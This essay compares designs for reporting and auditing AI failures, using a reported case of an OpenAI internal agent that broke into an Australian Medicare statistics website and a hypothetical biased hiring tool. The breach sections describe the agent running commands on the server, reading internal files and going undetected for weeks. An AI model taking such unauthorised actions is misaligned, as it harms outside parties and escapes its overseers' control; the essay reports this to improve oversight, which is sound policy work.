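If a public record affected sales, some people would try to manipulate it. A rival could file hundreds of invented complaints, or campaigners could flood the registry to make a point. Even obviously false reports can get into an open system. In the early 2000s an American doctor, James Laidler, reported to the government's vaccine safety database that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The report was entered, and staff removed it only after contacting him and getting his agreement.

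Language models make it easier to flood a registry with false reports, because they can describe the same invented failure in many different ways. Software projects have already had a similar problem. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in early 2026 after receiving too many worthless ones written with AI. A registry that paid no rewards would give people less reason to send such reports, but a developer's competitors would still have a motive to.

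Staff should judge a report by whether it contains something they can check, rather than reject everything written with AI. A user with poor English may need a chatbot's help to describe a genuine failure, and AI tools find real flaws.

Security researchers who advised Longpre and colleagues worried that near-identical reports could overwhelm the system, and suggested software that compares reports by meaning instead of exact wording. This software would group rewritten copies of one complaint, but it would also group honest complaints from many people about the same fault. The registry would still need another way to tell a coordinated campaign from a widespread failure.

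The best way to check a report is probably to confirm that the conversation took place. The reporter could give a link or session number, which the developer could look up in its logs. Since the developer has an interest in denying embarrassing cases, an outside auditor should repeat some of these checks. Reports without a confirmed conversation could stay in the registry as leads for investigators but not count towards any published rate. This would leave some honest people out of the rate, including those harmed by somebody else's AI system, such as rejected job applicants. They would need to offer other evidence, such as a letter or a recording.

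This evidence is often private. A chat log may contain a user's diagnosis, a client's accounts or a child's name. FLARE-AI's design includes software that scans reports for personal information. The design gives developers the full technical details and public databases fewer details. It also replaces the reporter's identity with a code, which could let a registry detect that 200 complaints came from one person without showing that person's name.

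Anonymity protects employees who report failures in their employer's product and customers who fear losing their accounts, but it prevents the registry's staff from asking them questions later. FLARE-AI makes contact details optional and explains why they help. For serious cases, a better model is NASA's practice of questioning pilots before removing their names. This approach depends on the registry keeping names from the developer, so if the registry uses the company's logs to confirm a conversation, it would need to do so without revealing who complained. It could send the company a batch of session numbers, only a few of which belong to reporters, or have an auditor search the logs.

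## How would each design handle the same failure?

A public reporting channel works only if someone outside the developer notices the failure. Services Australia, which runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, did not notice when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its websites in June 2026. It learned of the breach from OpenAI in September. Officials have since released much of the correspondence, which can be used to estimate how much sooner each design would have revealed the breach.

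That failure involved a very capable model and a very large company. A hypothetical case about a small firm's hiring tool tests the same designs on a more ordinary harm.

### The Medicare breach

On June 19, OpenAI was using an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a Services Australia website that publishes Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

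The agent found it could run commands on the server through the public page, without an account or password. It read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

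OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face. It then delayed telling the government because it wanted to give a full account, as Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. On September 10 it emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at the message about 36 hours later.

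| Stage, in Australian time | Days | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach on June 19 to OpenAI's internal record, by August 12 | Up to 54 | OpenAI had not noticed the breach |
| From the internal record to the email on September 10 | At least 29 | OpenAI wanted a fuller account first |
| From the email to the prime minister's office on September 19 | 9 | The email went to a general inbox, and staff had to confirm the flaw |
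| From the prime minister's office to the public on September 24 | 5 | The government was deciding how to respond |

A legal reporting deadline would have shortened only the second delay, because a company cannot report activity it has not yet detected. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and urgently alerted its staff.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed for an incident like this one, so officials were slow to consider what the incident meant beyond the one website.

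OpenAI also decided which events to disclose. Its agents had accessed the sites of a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria. Smalley and Greig reported that OpenAI considered the attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare too minor to meet its own disclosure criterion, because it "seemed consistent with public access". But Information Age reported that the agent had sought non-public data, so a regulator might have classed the attempt as a near miss.

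### Would New York have required a report?

New York's law was not in force in 2026. If it had been, it would have applied only if the agent ran on a frontier model that was developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. An outsider would find the New York condition hard to check for an unreleased model. The breach would also have had to fit one of the four clauses in the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

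- **Access to model weights, or their alteration or removal, resulting in death or injury.** This clause would not apply. The agent entered a government server, and nobody took or changed OpenAI's weights.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.** The agent's conduct might count as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which the law lists. But the harm was nowhere near fifty deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in lost property, even though the law counts intangible property.
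- **Loss of control, causing death or injury.** OpenAI arguably lost control of the agent, but nobody was hurt.
- **Deception of the developer that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.** This probably would not apply either. The agent exploited Services Australia's server, and OpenAI's notice to the agency does not describe any attempt to deceive OpenAI. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception would be irrelevant, because OpenAI had asked for research on medical spending.

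OpenAI therefore probably would not have had to report the breach. It would have had to if the legislature had removed the requirement of death or injury from the clause on loss of control. But the clause would then also cover many trivial cases, such as an agent that ignores an instruction and opens the wrong file. The law could avoid this by adding another test, such as unauthorised access to an outsider's computer.

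News of even a reportable breach might not have reached Australia quickly. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, so the 72-hour deadline would have expired by August 15, at least 26 days before OpenAI's email. But the report would have gone to DIGIT, New York's AI office. The reporting section does not require the developer or DIGIT to warn the victim, although DIGIT could have chosen to pass the report on.

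### Who would have learned of the breach?

**A public agency** would have done best if the law required developers to report this kind of failure. Australia now plans such a law. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that a new regulator could penalise companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly" or refuse independent checks of their models, which the country's AI Safety Institute would carry out. The review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", a description that fits the Medicare breach.

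Assuming a 72-hour deadline, the regulator would have known by mid-August. It could then have told Services Australia and demanded OpenAI's logs. The public would still have depended on what ministers chose to release. In November, the government published the review's 18 recommendations but initially held back the full report.

An agency that only tests finished models before release would probably have missed the breach, because the agent was running inside OpenAI.

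**Supervised private auditors** could have found the breach before OpenAI did, but only if they were already inside the company and searching its records. METR is now doing something close to this at OpenAI, where its work includes looking for misbehaviour that the company's own monitors missed. OpenAI announced that work in November, five months too late to catch the Medicare portal breach. An auditor who came for a few weeks to examine one public chatbot would have had no reason to look at the agent's logs.

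Even if an auditor had found the breach, it might not have been free to warn the victim. Under California's law, the auditor reports to its client, and the state investigates only auditors. An auditor bound by confidentiality might have known about the hole in a government server for weeks and been unable to tell anyone except OpenAI. A contract or statute could fix this by requiring the auditor to make sure the victim gets a prompt warning.

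**A licensed private regulator** of the kind Clark and Hadfield proposed could have required a continuous feed of data from OpenAI's internal agents. If its software had detected the attack, the regulator would have known on June 19, sooner than under any other design. It could also have fined OpenAI under its own rules. But developers choose their regulator, and OpenAI might have left one that demanded so much access for a competitor.

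The federal FRONTIER Act would require this type of oversight for the largest developers, with reports to the government at least every six months. An assessor who found the breach in August might not have had to report it until the end of the year, because the rule requiring a warning within 72 hours covers only imminent catastrophic danger.

**An Illinois-style annual audit** would have been slow. If an auditor had examined OpenAI's 2026 conduct and delivered its report at the end of March 2027, OpenAI would have had until the end of April, ten months after the breach, to publish a redacted version. The audit would have mentioned the breach only if it bore on whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework, for example because the framework promised close monitoring of internal agents. The Illinois audit does not cover the duty to report incidents.

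**A developer registry** like New York's would not have recorded the failure, because its form has no field for failures. New York makes each large frontier developer name three people whom officials can contact, but in September OpenAI needed to contact officials. The registry could have helped by also giving developers an urgent contact in each government, which would have left OpenAI with less excuse for writing to a general inbox.

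**An open incident database** built from news reports could not have listed the breach until the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it 97 days after it happened. After that, it could have offered the best public record of any design, with the names of OpenAI and the victim and links to the later documents.

Publicity may also have helped uncover the breach, since OpenAI's wider review came after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its own systems. Outsiders cannot know whether OpenAI would have searched as thoroughly without that disclosure, but the sequence is some evidence that publishing one failure can expose others.

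### A hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants

The following case is invented. Fennel, a company with twelve employees, sells a tool that screens job applications. It built the tool on a general-purpose model from a much larger developer. Fifty employers use the tool, and each receives 100 qualified applications a year, 90 from an ethnic majority and 10 from a minority. The tool advances 60 percent of the qualified majority applicants but only 40 percent of the qualified minority applicants.

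| | One employer | All 50 employers |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified minority applicants | 10 | 500 |
| Number who advance | 4 | 200 |
| Number who would advance at the majority's rate | 6 | 300 |

The tool denies 100 qualified people a chance at a job every year, but no single employer has much reason to suspect a problem. Even if the tool treated both groups equally, an employer would have about a 17 percent chance of seeing four or fewer of its ten minority applicants advance. Across all 50 employers, a gap this large would almost never arise by chance. Somebody therefore has to combine the employers' data to detect the problem. Fennel is in the best position to do this, but it also has the least reason to.

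New York's registry, the Illinois audit and the FRONTIER Act would not cover this failure. Fennel has not trained a frontier model, and its revenue is far below the thresholds for large developers. The company that made the underlying model is covered, but a biased hiring tool is not a catastrophic risk, so that company would not have to report the bias even if it found out about it.

A public agency for AI safety might miss the case for the same reason. An agency that enforces discrimination law could investigate, but it would usually need a complaint, and a rejected applicant doesn't see the other 99 rejections. The open incident database would also miss the case unless a journalist or a lawyer discovered the pattern first.

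An outside researcher could discover the failure by sending matched pairs of fictional applications that differed only in signs of ethnicity. If the tool consistently favoured one group, the researcher could report a reproducible flaw before any lawsuit. But the researcher would need access to the tool, and Fennel might object that the test broke its terms of service.

Three designs could find the bias if somebody applied them to hiring tools.

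- **Supervised private auditors** could calculate the selection rates from the combined data. California's register would make a qualified auditor easier to find, but it would not make Fennel hire one.
- **A licensed private regulator** could require every client to submit such data.
- **A register of products**, like the one Grabowicz and colleagues propose, could publish selection rates for competing tools, though Fennel would be measuring itself.

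New York City's hiring law comes closest to covering the case today, but it makes employers responsible for the audit, and each employer sees only a small part of the data. If Fennel's tool had rejected older applicants instead, an honest audit under that law could have missed the problem, because the law does not require a test for age.

### The designs side by side

The speed row concerns the Medicare breach and assumes that each design had been running in June 2026.

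| | Public agency | Supervised private auditors | Licensed private regulator | Illinois-style annual audit | Developer registry | Open incident database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independence** | Strong from industry, weaker from politicians | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Weak if developers can switch regulators freely | Developer chooses the auditor, and nobody inspects its work | State runs the list, but developers supply the facts | Strong from developers |
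| **Access** | Can demand records if the law allows | From a short review to daily access | Whatever its rules require | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Only what the form asks for | Published sources and submissions |
| **Speed** | Mid-August, with a 72-hour reporting rule | Days if embedded, otherwise months | Same day with live data, otherwise up to six months or so | About ten months | Never | 97 days |
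| **Coverage** | Medicare breach, if reportable; hiring tool only under discrimination law | Either, if somebody commissions the right audit | Either, if the government sets a target for it | Medicare breach, if it broke the developer's framework; never the hiring tool | Neither, in New York's version | Either, once somebody makes it public |
| **Funding** | Taxes or fees set by law | Usually the developer; possibly a pooled fund | Developers' fees | Developer | Large developers, in shares | Largely volunteer work |
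| **Public record** | What officials release | What the contract or law allows | Depends on the licence | Redacted report under the developer's name | Developer's name, without failures | Named allegations, with sources |

The table compares what the designs could do, but most of them do less now. The Australian regulator does not exist yet, and no government has licensed a private regulator that can monitor a developer's agents in real time. The open database is already running, so its weaknesses are better known than those of the other designs.

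### What the designs trade away

The people who work closest to the developer could have discovered the breach soonest, but they also depend most on the developer, for access and often for pay. A public agency is more independent, but it learns of an internal failure only when the developer or somebody with access reports it. Australia's government had all the legal powers of a state in June, but it didn't know about the breach until OpenAI wrote to it.

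Examining each developer in depth also makes it harder to cover many of them. Frontier laws can require detailed documents because they cover only a few companies. The same requirements would bankrupt Fennel, whose revenue might be less than the cost of a single AAL-2 audit. Thousands of small products need a cheap standard measurement and occasional checks, but these would reveal very little about an agent inside OpenAI.

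The threat of a fine gives a company a reason to report a failure it has found, but it can also discourage the company from looking for failures. Australia's review recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, modelled on the country's existing "Limited Use" rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Those rules restrict what agencies may do with information that a company shares about a cyberattack. The review also asked officials to consider making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model.

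These two recommendations can coexist if the law applies them to different cases. A developer might get protection for a near miss that it reports promptly, but none for harm to an outsider or for concealment. It would help if developers reported near misses to a body that cannot punish anyone, as pilots do with NASA. Australia's AI Safety Institute could take that role, but developers might hesitate to report to it because it would also check their models under the new law.

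### Which designs fit together

Compulsory incident reports and audits of a developer's logs are the most useful combination for frontier AI. The reports give the government early warning, and the audits show whether the reports are complete. If an auditor found ten serious failures in a random sample of logs, and the developer had reported only four of them, the regulator would know the official total was far too low. Illinois could get this benefit by adding incident reporting to the audit it already requires.

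An embedded auditor also works well with a public agency, provided the agency chooses the auditor or at least receives the report directly. The auditor has daily access and technical skill, and the agency has the power to act on the findings. The government still needs experts, though. When Australia announced its regulator, Prins Ralston, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the qualified people were in the plan.

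A registry adds little by itself, but it can hold the results of audits and incident investigations. An open database could run alongside it, independently of the state. If the database listed the Medicare breach and the official registry entry did not, anyone could ask the regulator why.

A design for hiring tools could combine a register of products with random audits of the vendors' pooled data. Fennel would file its selection rates each year, and an auditor assigned by the register would recalculate them for a small sample of companies. A levy on all vendors could pay for these audits. The agency that already enforces discrimination law could handle violations, so a new AI regulator would not have to learn employment law.

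Some designs undermine each other. A safe harbor for certified developers would reduce lawsuits over misuse, but some of the information in incident databases comes from court filings. A government that adopted both a safe harbor and an open database would need to replace that information, perhaps by making certified developers publish the claims they receive.

The frontier and product systems could share a record of which model each product uses. Suppose 30 hiring tools from different companies all disadvantaged the same group, and 26 of them ran on one developer's model. Each vendor might blame its own settings. A register that listed the underlying model would give officials a reason to question the model's developer, once they had checked how many of the unbiased tools also used it.
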